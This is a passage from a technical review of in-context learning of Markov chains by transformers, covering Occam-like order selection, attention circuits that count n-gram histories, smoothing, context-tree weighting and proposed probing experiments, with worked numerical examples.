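*In-Context Occam's Razor* is named after the principle of choosing the simplest explanation that fits. An earlier workshop version by Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues, *Can Transformers Learn Tasks of Varying Complexity In-context?*, considered only whether transformers can learn such tasks. The later paper adds that they prefer the simplest sufficient explanation, and concludes that this preference may be "an inherent inductive bias property of transformers trained on diverse task distributions". An inductive bias is a tendency to favour one explanation over another when both fit the data.

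The preference for simple explanations in the main experiment appears only when the training data reward it. A network trained only on order-3 chains didn't use bigrams on order-1 sequences, which it should have done if transformers favoured simple explanations whatever their training. The networks trained on the full regression problem didn't choose the simpler solution either. A weak built-in preference could still exist, because training on order 3 alone penalises any use of bigrams and might remove it.

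The preference for order-1 tables comes from the design of the training data. Half of the training sequences come from order-1 tables, which the order-3 prior almost never produces, so a network without this preference would lose about 42 bits on each of those sequences. Describing the network's behavior as the best response to its training mixture explains both why it succeeds when trained on two orders and why it fails when trained on one.

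Deora and colleagues' position is closer to this than their title suggests. They report the single-order experiment themselves and say that a network trained on one order shows no Occam-like bias. They explain their results in Bayesian terms, and "Occam's razor" is a common name for the way the marginal likelihood penalizes unneeded complexity. They also never told the network which order a sequence had, or that order-1 tables were a special case of order-3 tables. Learning the switch is a real result, because the failures at width 30 and with uneven mixtures show that training doesn't always find it.

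Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*, trace a preference for simple rules to the training loss. The loss summed over a sequence equals the number of bits needed to transmit the sequence one symbol at a time, if the sender and receiver use the same predictor and both update it after each symbol. A predictor that has to learn a complicated rule from the prompt makes poor predictions for longer, so the sequence takes more bits to transmit. Minimising the loss therefore favours networks that extract simple rules that fit the prompt.

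This argument applies to LSTMs as well as transformers. What counts as simple depends on the training data. For a network trained only on order-3 chains, an order-1 table is no simpler than any other, because the network still learns the table's 27 rows separately. The argument therefore explains why training on a mixture of orders produces an Occam's razor, but gives no reason to expect one after training on a single order.

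Other experiments suggest that the training mixture may not fully determine a transformer's predictions. *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* (2023) reports that large transformers trained on several families of functions closely follow the Bayesian predictor. Transformers can also generalise to families they never saw in training, but they depart from the Bayesian predictor when they do. Some of their behaviour on unfamiliar data must then come from the architecture or the training process. Testing a network on order 2 after training it on orders 1 and 3 is another case of unfamiliar data. If that network departed from the Bayesian predictor, the difference was too small to show in the comparison with raw counts.

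The comparison that Feder and Urbanke suggest, on prompts with evenly balanced evidence, could reveal a built-in preference. The uneven training mixtures would suit this test. If the share of order-1 sequences in training rises from 10% to 90%, an ideal predictor's odds for order 3 fall by a factor of 81 on every prompt, whatever its length. Deora and colleagues trained networks across this range but compared them with bigrams and tetragrams, not with these odds.

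## How attention heads count longer histories

To predict from trigrams or tetragrams, a network has to find every earlier place in the prompt where the last two or three symbols occurred, then average the symbols that came next. The original induction head matches only one symbol, so a circuit for order k has to collect more information at each position before comparing positions. D'Angelo and colleagues specify every weight of such a circuit.

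They use a simplified transformer with two layers of attention and no feed-forward part (the part of a layer that processes each position separately). Each head appends its output to the numbers at a position instead of adding it to them, so everything the head has copied stays in its own slot, where it is easy to read.

### Copying, then matching

The first layer has k heads. At every position, head 1 copies the symbol one place back, head 2 copies the symbol two places back, and so on up to k. Each head scores positions by distance alone, giving a large score to one distance and zero to all others. The softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so nearly all the attention goes to that one distance. After this layer, each position holds its own symbol and the k symbols before it.

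The second layer has a single head. It compares the last k symbols of the prompt with the k symbols before each earlier position, and adds β to that position's score for every place where they agree. The head then uses the attention as weights to average the symbols at those positions, which are the symbols that came right after each k-symbol history.

When k = 2, the twelve symbols 0 1 1 0 1 0 0 1 1 1 0 1 end in the history 0 1.

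| Position | Two symbols before it | Symbol there | Places that match 0 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 7 | 1 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 0 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 1 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | 1 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 12 | 1 0 | 1 | 0 |

If β is very large, positions 3, 6 and 9 share all the attention equally. Their symbols are 1, 0 and 1, so the head assigns a probability of 2/3 to a 1, which is the trigram frequency. In general, when attention is very sharp, the circuit computes raw (k+1)-gram frequencies.

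Each mismatch divides a position's weight by e^β, but there are usually many more partial matches than exact ones. If all histories are equally common, exact matches get a share of about

( e^β / (e^β + V − 1) )^k

of the attention, where V is the number of symbols. With three symbols and order 3, this is 49% for β = 2 and 96% for β = 5. Longer histories and larger alphabets need sharper attention.

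### Fewer heads or fewer layers

A circuit with one head per symbol of history needs more heads as the order k grows. Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024) asked in *Transformers on Markov Data* whether this growth is necessary. One alternative is to use more layers. A single head in the first layer combines each position with its neighbour, so every position holds two symbols. The next layer combines positions two apart, so each holds four, and each further layer doubles the number again until a final head can do the matching.

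The paper's theorem gives the number of layers for a chain of order k as log₂(k + 1), rounded up, but this appears to leave out the matching layer. For order 1 the formula gives one layer, while the paper's construction has two. For order 7 it gives three, which one of the paper's lower bounds rules out. Adding one layer to the formula makes it agree with both the construction and the lower bound.

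The main result shows that a transformer needs only three layers with one head each, whatever the order of the chain. A head can copy a weighted sum of k symbols, though not the k symbols separately. Each symbol in the sum counts twice as much as the one after it, so no two histories of the same length give the same sum, for the same reason that each number has only one binary representation.

Recognising when two sums are equal is harder. Attention compares two lists of numbers by their dot product, which means multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. For order 2 and the history 0 1, the older symbol has weight 2/3 and the newer one 1/3. These are the comparisons with each possible earlier history:

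| Earlier history | Weight on 0 and on 1 | Dot product with 0 1 | Dot product at unit length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 1 | 2/3, 1/3 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| 0 0 | 1, 0 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| 1 0 | 1/3, 2/3 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| 1 1 | 0, 1 | 0.33 | 0.45 |

With the plain dot product, the head would score 0 0 higher than an exact match. If every list is first scaled to the same length, only the exact match gives a dot product of 1. Layer normalisation, a standard transformer component, can do this scaling. In the construction, the first layer summarises the k symbols ending with the current one, the second summarises the k symbols before the current one, and the third compares the two kinds of summary.

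*What One Cannot, Two Can* reduces this to two layers. Two heads in the first layer can compute both summaries, but the paper's main theorem replaces one of these heads with the feed-forward part. The remaining head summarises the k symbols before each position, with weights that triple at each step back (3, 9 and 27 for order 3). The oldest symbol has more than two-thirds of the total weight, so a threshold can pick it out. The feed-forward part subtracts it and adds the current symbol with weight 1. This gives the other summary, with weights 1, 3 and 9 for the current symbol and the two before it.

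| Construction | Layers | Heads in the first layer | Other parts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy each symbol separately | 2 | k | None |
| Double the stretch at each layer | 1 + log₂(k + 1), rounded up | 1 | None |
| Compute the two summaries in turn | 3 | 1 | Feed-forward part, layer normalisation |
| Compute the two summaries at once | 2 | 2 | Feed-forward part, layer normalisation |
| Work out one summary from the other | 2 | 1 | Feed-forward part, layer normalisation |

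The last two constructions keep 6V + 3 values at each position, or 21 for three symbols, whatever the order k. Longer histories require more precision instead, as the number of bits needed for each weight grows with k and with the logarithm of the prompt length. With doubling weights, the summaries of eight 0s and of seven 0s followed by a 1, scaled to unit length, have a dot product of about 0.999992. The head would have to multiply its scores by about 130,000 to give the exact match even e times the weight of this near miss. A circuit with eight copying heads achieves the same ratio with a multiplier of β = 1.

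In all of these theorems, the constructions output raw frequencies directly. A standard transformer ends in another softmax, so it would also have to turn the frequencies into something like their logarithms first.

### Lower bounds

Rajaraman and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the size of a one-layer transformer that can do this task. For a chain of order 3 with three symbols, a one-layer transformer with H heads, d numbers per position and p bits per number can match the counts closely only if 2pH + dp + 2 is at least a third of the prompt length. This limit rules out one layer only for prompts much longer than those in most experiments. With one head, 64 numbers per position and 16 bits per number, the prompt must be longer than 3,174 symbols.

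Their other bounds apply to attention-only transformers, which have no feed-forward layers or layer normalisation. A two-layer network of this kind needs at least k − 2 heads in its first layer to give its highest attention weight to exact matches and to nothing else. With a single head, each position holds only its own symbol and one mixture of earlier symbols, and dot products of these can't single out an exact match on four or more places.

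The proof assumes that attention in every layer but the last depends only on positions, not on symbols. To support this, the researchers averaged the first-layer attention of a trained order-1 network over 100 sequences and found that it hardly varied. It varied more at higher orders, where the bound matters most, so the assumption is less well supported there. The bound also applies to only one way of counting, and a network might reach the same predictions another way.

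### What small networks learn

Training may not find suitable weights even when a theorem proves they exist. Edelman and colleagues had reported that networks with a single head per layer did no better than bigrams on higher-order chains. Rajaraman and colleagues trained such networks for longer on random binary chains. Two-layer networks reached low loss up to order 4, and three-layer networks up to order 8, the highest order they tried. These networks had feed-forward parts and layer normalisation, so the bounds for attention-only transformers don't apply to them.

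The difficulty of the order-8 test depends on the sequence length, which the researchers chose by searching between 32 and 1,024 symbols. A binary order-8 chain has 256 histories, so each appears only about four times on average even in a sequence of 1,024 symbols. A low loss doesn't show that the network used the summaries in the proof. That method needs enormous scores at order 8, which is a reason to doubt that the network used it.

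*What One Cannot, Two Can* gives more direct evidence at low orders, using attention maps from two-layer, single-head networks trained on binary chains of orders 1 to 3. At order 3, first-layer attention rose steadily over the three previous positions and dropped to zero beyond them, as in the construction. Second-layer attention closely resembled the pattern needed for exact counting.

The paper's proof about training is much narrower. It covers only order-1 chains and a reduced network, and it assumes that the feed-forward part already works perfectly. Gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step to lower the loss, first learns how much attention each distance gets and then how sharp the matching is. Under these conditions, the loss approaches the best possible value as the sequences get longer.

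Deora and colleagues' main network had enough heads in each layer to copy each symbol separately at order 3.

### Partial matches

At moderate values of β, the second-layer head also gives some attention to histories that agree only in part. D'Angelo and colleagues call this soft context matching. If M is the number of matching places, each earlier position gets a weight proportional to

exp(β × M)

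For sequence A (0011 eight times, then 00), the current history is 0 0. With k = 2 and β = 2, the 32 earlier transitions get these weights:

| History | Next symbol | Positions | Matching places | Weight of each | Share of attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 | 1 | 8 | 2 | e⁴ = 54.6 | 77.6% |
| 0 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | e² = 7.4 | 10.5% |
| 1 0 | 0 | 8 | 1 | e² = 7.4 | 10.5% |
| 1 1 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 1.4% |

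Exact matches receive about 78% of the attention. The next symbol was a 1 after 0 0 and after 0 1, so the circuit predicts a 1 with probability 0.776 + 0.105, or about 0.88. Other values of β give the following results on the same sequence:

| β | Attention on exact matches | Chance of a 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 53% | 0.73 |
| 2 | 78% | 0.88 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.99 |
| No limit | 100% | 1.00 |

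When β = 0, the head weights every position equally and predicts from single-symbol frequencies. As β grows without limit, its prediction approaches the raw trigram frequency, which is too confident after eight observations. The add-one estimate is 0.90, which a β of about 2.2 would reproduce here. As long as β is finite, any symbol that has followed some history in the prompt gets a probability above zero.

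### A mixture over orders

D'Angelo and colleagues show that this prediction can also be written as a weighted average over orders. The weight of an exact match at k = 2 is e^(2β). If we write γ for e^β − 1, this equals (1 + γ)², or 1 + 2γ + γ². An exact match therefore counts once as an order-0 observation, once for each of its two places as an order-1 observation, and once as an order-2 observation. Summed over all positions, order i has a weight proportional to

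γ^i × (number of matches on i places)

where a position that agrees on more than i places counts once for every choice of i of them. For sequence A with β = 2, γ is 6.39, and the mixture is:

| Order | Matches | Matches × γ^i | Weight in the mixture | Chance of a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 32 | 5.7% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 32 | 204 | 36.3% | 0.75 |
| 2 | 8 | 327 | 58.0% | 1.00 |

The average is again 0.88. Exact matches get 78% of the attention, but order 2 has a weight of only 58% because exact matches also contribute to the lower orders. Yet in the earlier example, fitting add-one bigrams and trigrams to an output of 0.88 put 95% of the weight on order 2. Such fitted weights describe the output and can differ greatly from the weights inside the circuit.

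Engineers averaged over orders long before transformers. Jelinek–Mercer smoothing, from 1980, predicts with a weighted average of the unigram, bigram and longer n-gram frequencies. Its weights are the same for every prompt, or tuned on separate data. In the attention circuit, the weights change with the number of matches in the prompt, so a longer history gets more weight if it has occurred often. (This adjustment is not yet a way of identifying the chain's order.)

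The circuit also uses matches that skip the most recent symbol. Its order-1 prediction of 0.75 for sequence A is the average of 1/2, from positions that match on the last symbol, and 1, from positions that match on the symbol before it. In this sequence, the next symbol is always the opposite of the symbol two places back, so the matches that skip the last symbol are the useful ones. Jelinek–Mercer smoothing would use only the 1/2 for order 1, and with the same weights on the orders it would predict 0.79.

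Katz back-off, from 1987, selects one order for each prediction instead of averaging across orders. It uses the longest history that has occurred before. The circuit similarly falls back to shorter histories. If the full history is new, the top order has no matches and all the weight goes to the lower ones.

If all places in the history have the same β, very sharp attention doesn't always approach Katz's rule, though D'Angelo and colleagues describe it as doing so. For example, if a sequence is 01 repeated eight times and then a 1, the history 1 1 is new, so Katz's rule uses only the last symbol. A 1 was followed by a 0 seven times and by a 1 once, so the rule gives a 1 a chance of 1/8. In the circuit, each of the 15 earlier transitions matches in exactly one place, so they all have the same weight and a 1 gets a chance of 8/15, however large β is. The prediction approaches 1/8 only if β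 is much larger for the most recent symbol than for the older one.

### How sharp the attention should be

Partial matches can help even under the independent Dirichlet prior, because they pull a prediction from few observations away from extreme values, much as add-one smoothing does. D'Angelo and colleagues therefore choose β so that the partial matches have, on average, the same total weight as the added counts of the ideal rule. For a prompt of T symbols and an added count of α per symbol, their approximation is

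β ≈ ln( 1 + V / [ (1 + α V^(k+1) / (T − k − 1))^(1/k) − 1 ] )

With five symbols, order 2 and α = 1, the right β is about 1.6 at 32 symbols, 2.0 at 64 and 4.4 at 1,024. The attention should therefore become sharper as data accumulate. But the circuit's β is a fixed weight, so one value can't be right for every prompt length.

The partial matches may add the right total number of observations but divide them wrongly among the symbols. For sequence A, the formula gives β = 2.86, and the partial matches then add the equivalent of 2.06 observations. Add-one smoothing would add two, one for each symbol. The partial matches instead add 1.52 to the 1s and 0.55 to the 0s, so the circuit predicts a 1 with probability 0.95, compared with 0.90 under add-one smoothing.

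### The BOS token as added counts

A BOS token at the start of the sequence lets the circuit reproduce the ideal rule exactly. The construction represents this token as an equal share of every symbol, and the second-layer head gives it the same score for every prompt. Attention on it therefore adds the same amount to each symbol before everything is divided by the total.

To add α to every count, the BOS token needs the weight of αV exact matches, so its score must be kβ + ln(αV). As β grows, partial matches lose their influence and the prediction becomes

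(n(v) + α) / (n + αV)

When α = 1, this is the add-one rule, with the same counts n(v) and n as before. On sequence A, the BOS token then gets 20% of the attention and each of the eight exact matches gets 10%. Half of the BOS token's share goes to the 1s, which gives 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9, the same as the add-one trigram estimate.

Together, the two kinds of smoothing can also smooth the prediction too much. If β stays at 2 and the BOS token still has the weight of two exact matches, the prediction for a 1 falls to 0.82.

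### Comparing hand-built and trained circuits

D'Angelo and colleagues tested three kinds of two-layer model on order-2 chains with five symbols. The hand-built model has the weights described above, with β either set by formula or trained. The trained disentangled model has the same simplified architecture, but training adjusts all its weights. The third model is a standard transformer of width 64, with a feed-forward part and layer normalisation. The researchers measured the KL divergence of each model's predictions from the true transition probabilities.

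Under the independent prior without a BOS token, the hand-built model with β = 100 behaved like a raw trigram counter and did badly on short prompts. When the formula adjusted β to the prompt length, the hand-built model came close to the ideal predictor. The trained models also came close. With a BOS token, even the hand-built model with β = 100 was close to the ideal.

Without a BOS token, the trained model spread its attention over exact and partial matches, whereas with one it attended to exact matches and the BOS token. The experimenters had fixed the token's even representation in advance, so the model only had to learn how much attention to give it.

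The hierarchical prior is a better test of partial matches because it links the rows of the transition table. Under this prior, all three kinds of model performed about equally well and clearly beat every add-constant rule tested. The hand-built model had only two trained parameters, one β for each position in the history. The trained networks attended to partial matches even when a BOS token was available.

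The trained β was larger for the most recent symbol than for the older one. D'Angelo and colleagues attribute this to the hierarchical prior, under which histories that end in the same symbol have similar rows. Two such rows' probabilities for the same next symbol have a correlation of about 0.55, given the overall symbol frequencies and the setting they used (η = 5). The correlation is zero for two histories that share only the older symbol.

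By this reasoning, a match on the older symbol alone should get no more weight than no match. But the circuit adds a separate score for each position, so it can weight an exact match above a match on the recent symbol alone only if β for the older symbol is positive. A positive β also adds weight to matches on the older symbol alone. The researchers don't claim that the trained values are the best possible.

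A larger β for the recent symbol also does not always help. On sequence A, raising that β from 2 to 3 and lowering the older symbol's β from 2 to 1 reduces the predicted chance of a 1 from 0.88 to 0.73, because the older symbol is the one that matters there.

A further result, from D'Angelo and colleagues, helps explain why the matching head tests whether symbols are equal and has no special weights for particular symbols. Renaming all the symbols leaves the task unchanged. They prove that, under idealised training, a disentangled network that starts out treating all symbols alike will continue to do so. If its first layer copies symbols as described, its second layer can then only test them for equality. The proof doesn't determine which positions the second layer compares, and would also allow it to compare the last symbol with the one two places before it.

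### Constructed weights, attention maps and interventions

The theorems and hand-built models show that attention can count longer histories and smooth the counts. The evidence that trained networks do so comes from their weights and attention maps. The standard transformer trained on hierarchical chains is particularly useful evidence for the copying heads, because its first-layer heads learned to copy from one and two places back even though it had ordinary learned representations of the symbols and the usual extra parts. In the disentangled network trained without a BOS token, the researchers set the first layer to copy before training, so that network shows only that training preserved the copying heads.

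Attention maps show where a head gets its information, but later parts of a standard network could still change the result. D'Angelo and colleagues did not run a causal test, which would involve removing or altering a head in a trained network to see how the network's predictions changed.

The hand-built circuit gives predictions for such a test. With k = 2 and β = 2, erasing the output of the head that copies from two places back would lower the chance of a 1 on sequence A from 0.88 to 0.50. The circuit could still match the last symbol, so it could still make some use of bigrams on other prompts. Erasing the head that copies the previous symbol should impair the circuit more. That copy is used at earlier positions for the comparison with the last symbol, and it supplies the second-last symbol at the current position. Without it, the second layer has nothing to match, and the circuit can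 predict only from single-symbol frequencies.

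## How a network could choose between orders

A circuit that counts what followed one, two or three symbols of history still needs a way to weight those counts. In the soft-matching formula of D'Angelo and colleagues, the weight on each order depends only on the sharpness β and on how many earlier histories match the present one. The symbols that followed those histories change the prediction but not the weights, so an order keeps its weight even if it has predicted badly throughout the prompt.

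Sequences A (0011 eight times, then 00) and B (00010111 four times, then 00) both end in 00. In each, eight earlier positions match both of these symbols, eight match only the last, eight match only the first, and eight match neither. With k = 2 and β = 2, the circuit therefore gives order 2 the same weight, 58%, in both. But the marginal likelihoods favour order 2 by 7.3 million to 1 in A and order 1 by 3.3 to 1 in B.

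This is an inference from the formula, not a criticism of the original experiments, which trained each network on only one order. At the end of B, the wrong weights don't make the prediction worse, because every order predicts 1/2 there. But a single head with fixed β can't explain the network that Deora and colleagues trained on orders 1 and 3. A head with attention sharp enough to count tetragrams on order-3 sequences would count them on order-1 sequences too. To use bigrams instead, it would need a β near zero for the two older symbols.

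### Scoring each order by its past predictions

The network needs a record of how well each order has predicted so far. The marginal likelihood is such a record. For orders 1 and 2 with equal prior probability, it is enough to know the difference between the logarithms:

S = sum over past symbols x of [ log₂ P₂(x) − log₂ P₁(x) ]

Here P₁ and P₂ are the two orders' add-one predictions for that symbol, given the symbols before it. The posterior probability of order 2 is 1 / (1 + 2^(−S)). S is 22.8 for A and −1.7 for B.

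In principle, a transformer could calculate S in three layers. The first layer copies earlier symbols into each position. In the second layer, one head per order finds earlier occurrences of the history just before the current symbol and looks up what followed them. The feed-forward part then takes the logarithm of the resulting probability of the current symbol. The third layer averages these logarithms over the prompt, and its feed-forward part converts the averages into weights for each order's prediction of the next symbol.

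Such a circuit would work only if it predicted each symbol from the symbols before it, which a transformer can do because attention excludes later symbols. If the network used frequencies from the whole prompt, each symbol would help to predict itself and the highest order would always fit best. The frequencies also need smoothing, since the logarithm of zero is infinite. Attention produces average scores, so the network has to multiply them by the length of the prompt to get totals. An average advantage of 0.1 bits per symbol means odds of 2 to 1 after 10 symbols and 1,024 to 1 after 100.

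### A table of frequencies

In an appendix, Deora and colleagues construct part of this calculation using a two-layer transformer without feed-forward parts. A first-layer head copies the previous symbol into each position. The second layer has one head for each of the V symbols. The head for symbol v attends equally to every position right after a v, so its output is the frequency of each symbol after v. Together, these heads produce the whole table of bigram frequencies, whereas an ordinary induction head produces only the row for the current symbol. For order s, the construction needs V^s heads in the second layer.

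The whole table is useful because every history provides evidence about the order. In A, half of the log evidence for order 2 comes from what followed the 1s, even though the prompt ends in a 0.

However, the construction stops at the table and doesn't calculate the posterior or use it to weight the predictions. The frequencies also don't show how much data they are based on. If B continues in the same pattern, its frequencies stay the same while the odds for order 1 keep rising, so the network would have to recover the counts in some other way.

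The trained networks can't have used this construction unchanged. With three symbols, the order-3 table needs 27 heads in one layer, and the main network had six. Some of the two-layer networks had only one head in the second layer, and Deora and colleagues report that these also inferred the order, though they matched tetragrams less closely. One head could be enough if the first layer's feed-forward part labelled each position with its last four symbols. A second-layer head that attended evenly to the whole prompt would then collect the frequency of every run of four symbols. Deora and colleagues don't explain how their networks infer the order, and they list the circuit responsible as an open question.

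### Context-tree weighting

*An Information-Theoretic Approach to Understanding Transformers’ In-Context Learning of Variable-Order Markov Chains* (Zhou, Tian and Diggavi, 2026) studies chains in which the number of past symbols needed to predict the next one depends on the history. Markov's sequence of vowels and consonants is nearly an example, since a transition table with one row for histories ending in a vowel and two for those ending in a consonant would capture most of the pattern.

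A tree describes such a chain. Its root stands for no history, the nodes below it for the last symbol, and the nodes below those for the last two. Each branch ends where older symbols no longer affect the next one. There are five possible trees with two symbols and a maximum depth of 2, and about 6 × 10²⁵ with three symbols and a maximum depth of 5. Context-tree weighting computes the Bayes mixture over all of them with one calculation per node, which is only 364 calculations in the larger case.

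Take a new sequence, C, which is 11011000 four times and then 11. After a 1, the symbol before it determines what comes next: 0 1 always leads to a 1, and 1 1 always leads to a 0. After a 0, both symbols follow equally often, whatever came before the 0. With a maximum depth of 2 and the last 32 symbols as data, the method works from the longest histories towards the root:

1. For each two-symbol history, calculate the probability of the symbols that followed it, using the formula for marginal likelihoods. This gives 1/9 for 0 1 and for 1 1, and 1/630 for 0 0 and for 1 0.
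2. For the history 0, average two probabilities: 1/218,790 if the last symbol is enough, and 1/630² = 1/396,900 if the symbol before it also matters. For the history 1, average 1/218,790 and 1/9² = 1/81.
3. For the root, average the probability with no history at all, about 1 in 19.8 billion, and the product of the two results from step 2.

The equal averages correspond to a fair coin that decides at each node whether the branch ends, as in the sources of *Learning Universal Predictors*. The final result is the probability of the sequence averaged over all five trees. The same numbers also give the posterior weight on each length of history:

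| Sequence and present history | No history | Last symbol | Last two symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, at 0 0 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |
| B, at 0 0 | 80% | 13% | 7% |
| C, after a 0 | 0.2% | 64% | 35% |
| C, after a 1 | 0.2% | under 0.1% | 99.7% |

These weights separate A from B, which the match counts could not do. They also differ within C because the method chooses a length separately for each part of the tree.

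A predictor that assigns every chain a single order would treat C differently. In C, the evidence favours two symbols of history by about 2,700 to 1 after a 1, but one symbol by 1.8 to 1 after a 0. Because a single order has to cover both cases, this predictor combines the evidence into odds of about 1,490 to 1 for order 2. It then uses order 2 even after a 0, where the older symbol makes no difference. The order the ideal predictor uses after a 0 therefore depends on whether the training chains had fixed or variable orders.

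### What transformers learned on variable-order chains

Zhou and colleagues trained transformers on sequences from a three-symbol alphabet, with prompts of up to 1,536 symbols and trees of depth at most 5. They trained on 20,000 random trees and tested on 8,192 new ones. A one-layer network did only slightly better than unigrams. Networks with two or more layers came close to context-tree weighting throughout the prompt, and the small gains from extra layers levelled off at four.

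They also tested Kneser–Ney smoothing, a standard n-gram method that mostly relies on a single maximum length of history. It did much worse, even with its main setting tuned. Its loss stopped falling when the maximum length was too short, and with a long enough maximum it wasted data wherever a short history would have been enough.

These networks had learned how much history each position in a sequence needs, but they had much less practice telling overall orders apart. In Zhou and colleagues' prior over trees, each branch ends at a node with probability 0.15, so 15% of chains are order 0, nearly 85% are order 5, and only 0.3% are orders 1 to 4 combined. A network trained on these chains would almost never have to distinguish an order-2 chain from an order-3 chain.

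Feed-forward layers were important for this task. Attention-only networks did considerably worse than both context-tree weighting and a full four-layer network. A two-layer network with one head per layer also did badly, although such networks can learn fixed-order chains.

The researchers also specify a transformer that carries out context-tree weighting in D + 2 layers, where D is the maximum depth. The first layer copies earlier symbols into each position, and in the second, a separate head for each history length collects next-symbol frequencies. As in the construction by Deora and colleagues, these frequencies don't show how many times a history occurred, so a 1 following it eight times out of eight looks the same as one out of one.

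To recover the counts, the second layer also collects how often each symbol came before each history. In A, half of the 32 transitions start from a 0, and half of those 0s come after another 0, so the history 0 0 occurred 32 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 8 times. The network gets the total of 32 from its information about positions.

Once the counts are available, the feed-forward part can calculate each history's prediction and its evidence. The remaining D layers do the averaging, one level of the tree per layer. At each level, the heads retrieve the evidence for sibling histories from elsewhere in the prompt. For example, if the current history is 0 0, the network also needs the evidence for 1 0.

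For a depth of 5, this takes seven layers, but trained networks with two layers already came close to the ideal. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a feed-forward part can approximate the right weights from the counts for the present history alone. In A, for example, a 1 followed 0 0 all eight times but followed 0 only eight times out of sixteen. With that many observations, the difference is strong evidence that the older symbol matters. In B, both frequencies are 1/2, so they give no such evidence.

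To test their suggestion, they set the copying and counting layers by hand, trained only the parts after them, and withheld some of the counts. The loss rose as they withheld more. An ordinary trained two-layer network performed more like the versions with all the counts than like those missing some. The curves were close together, though, and two networks can have similar losses while using different methods.

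The attention maps give more direct evidence that the networks count. In the early layers, some heads attended to positions a few places back, as copying requires. Other heads, mostly from the second layer onwards, attended to positions that matched the current history, with different heads matching histories of different lengths. Zhou and colleagues checked one head at two positions and found that it attended to exactly the positions that matched the last three symbols. The maps do not show how the network weights the counts.

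Feder and Urbanke propose a similar division of labour for their own sources, in which attention selects and accumulates the statistics and the feed-forward part learns to turn them into a forecast. If networks also choose between orders this way, attention maps alone won't show the choice.

### Choosing a distance

*Selective Induction Heads* (D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion, 2025) describes a circuit that chooses by past success, though in a different task. All the sequences share one transition table, which the network can store in its weights. In each sequence, the next symbol depends on one earlier symbol a fixed distance back (the lag), for example one, two or three places. The lag varies between sequences, so the network has to infer it from the prompt.

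The circuit has three layers of attention:

1. At each position, the first layer looks up how probable the stored table makes the current symbol for each candidate distance. It scales these probabilities so that they sum to one, which gives each distance a share of the credit.
2. The second layer averages each distance's shares over the prompt, using several heads so that the distances don't get mixed up.
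3. The third layer gives each distance a weight proportional to exp(β × average share) and copies the symbols at those distances. The output step then applies the stored table.

Suppose the candidate distances are 1 and 2, and the stored table gives a probability of 0.9 that the next symbol is the opposite of the one at the right distance. In A, every symbol is the opposite of the one two places back. Distance 2 gets a share of 0.5 when both distances fit and 0.9 when only distance 2 fits. These cases occur equally often, so distance 2 averages 0.7 and distance 1 averages 0.3. With β = 10, the odds for distance 2 are e⁴, or about 55 to 1.

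The circuit averages the evidence instead of adding it up, so its odds are the same after 4 symbols as after 32, while the Bayesian odds grow from 81:1 to about 1.9 × 10¹⁵:1. A very large β makes the circuit simply pick the distance with the highest average, as the trained networks learned to do. This works well for long prompts but ignores any uncertainty in short ones.

Trained three-layer networks, both standard and simplified, performed as well as the hand-built circuit and had similar attention maps. Two-layer networks with attention alone couldn't solve the task. The researchers proved only in simpler cases that the correct distance has the highest expected score, and supported the general claim with simulations.

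*Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) studies sequences in which each symbol depends on one earlier symbol, and a random draw picks how far back that symbol is. The probabilities of these distances stay the same within a sequence but differ between sequences. With an alphabet of three symbols and up to three distances, such a source has 8 free parameters, compared with 54 for a full order-3 table. *Bayesian Context Trees* (2020) describes such mixtures as a form of higher-order chain that needs fewer parameters, and tree models as a much more flexible class.

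The ideal weights on the distances have no simple formula here, so the paper's three-layer circuit approximates them with one step of mirror descent. This optimisation method starts with equal weights, multiplies each by an exponential that grows with how much increasing that weight would improve the fit, then rescales the weights to sum to one. A single step gives the same formula as the selective circuit, with β as the step size. D'Angelo and Flammarion prove that the result is a first-order approximation of the Bayesian ideal. They also report that trained networks matched the circuit's predictions, attention patterns and stored table, and that deeper networks did about as well as several steps of mirror descent.

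The two tasks use the same formula but need different final weights. If a sequence uses distance 1 for 60% of its symbols and distance 2 for the rest, the weights should settle near 60% and 40%. If it uses one distance throughout, the weight on that distance should approach 100%, as the weight on one order should when a network chooses between orders.

Choosing an order is harder than choosing a distance. The candidate distances all use the same stored table, so none has extra parameters to fit to the prompt, and in a long prompt the one that fits best is the right one. A higher order has a larger table, so its score has to include a penalty for learning that table from the prompt. To choose between orders, the selective circuit has to replace the stored probabilities with each order's add-one predictions from the prompt so far.

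### Looking for an order signal

Neither Deora and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues locate a signal for the order inside a trained network. Researchers could look for one with a probe, a simple model trained to read a quantity from a network's internal values. They could then alter those values and see how the network's predictions change.

A probe that distinguishes order-1 from order-3 sequences would prove little, because it might use only symbol frequencies. These tend to be more even in order-3 sequences, since an order-3 table averages over more random rows. S would be a better target. Sequences A and B have the same symbol and bigram counts, but a probe that tracks S must give different values for them. Its output should rise quickly during A and end slightly below zero in B.

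The next step would be to show that the network uses this signal. Suppose experimenters run the network on A but replace the signal with its value from B, leaving the counts unchanged. The new value puts 77% of the weight on order 1, so the predicted chance of a 1 should fall from 0.90 to about 0.59. If they erase the signal instead, the network should blend its bigram and trigram estimates in the same proportions whatever the evidence. If the estimates themselves also get worse, the experimenters have probably removed part of the counting circuit.

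A network might also compare longer and shorter counts only for the present history, with no single signal for the whole prompt, as in the two-layer explanation by Zhou and colleagues. Sequences like C could reveal this if the counts after 1 0 and 0 0 were slightly uneven, so that orders 1 and 2 made different predictions after a 0. A network that pooled all the evidence would use order 2 after a 0, because the older symbol matters so much after a 1. A network that used only the counts after 0s would divide its weight between the two orders.

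## How the ability develops during training

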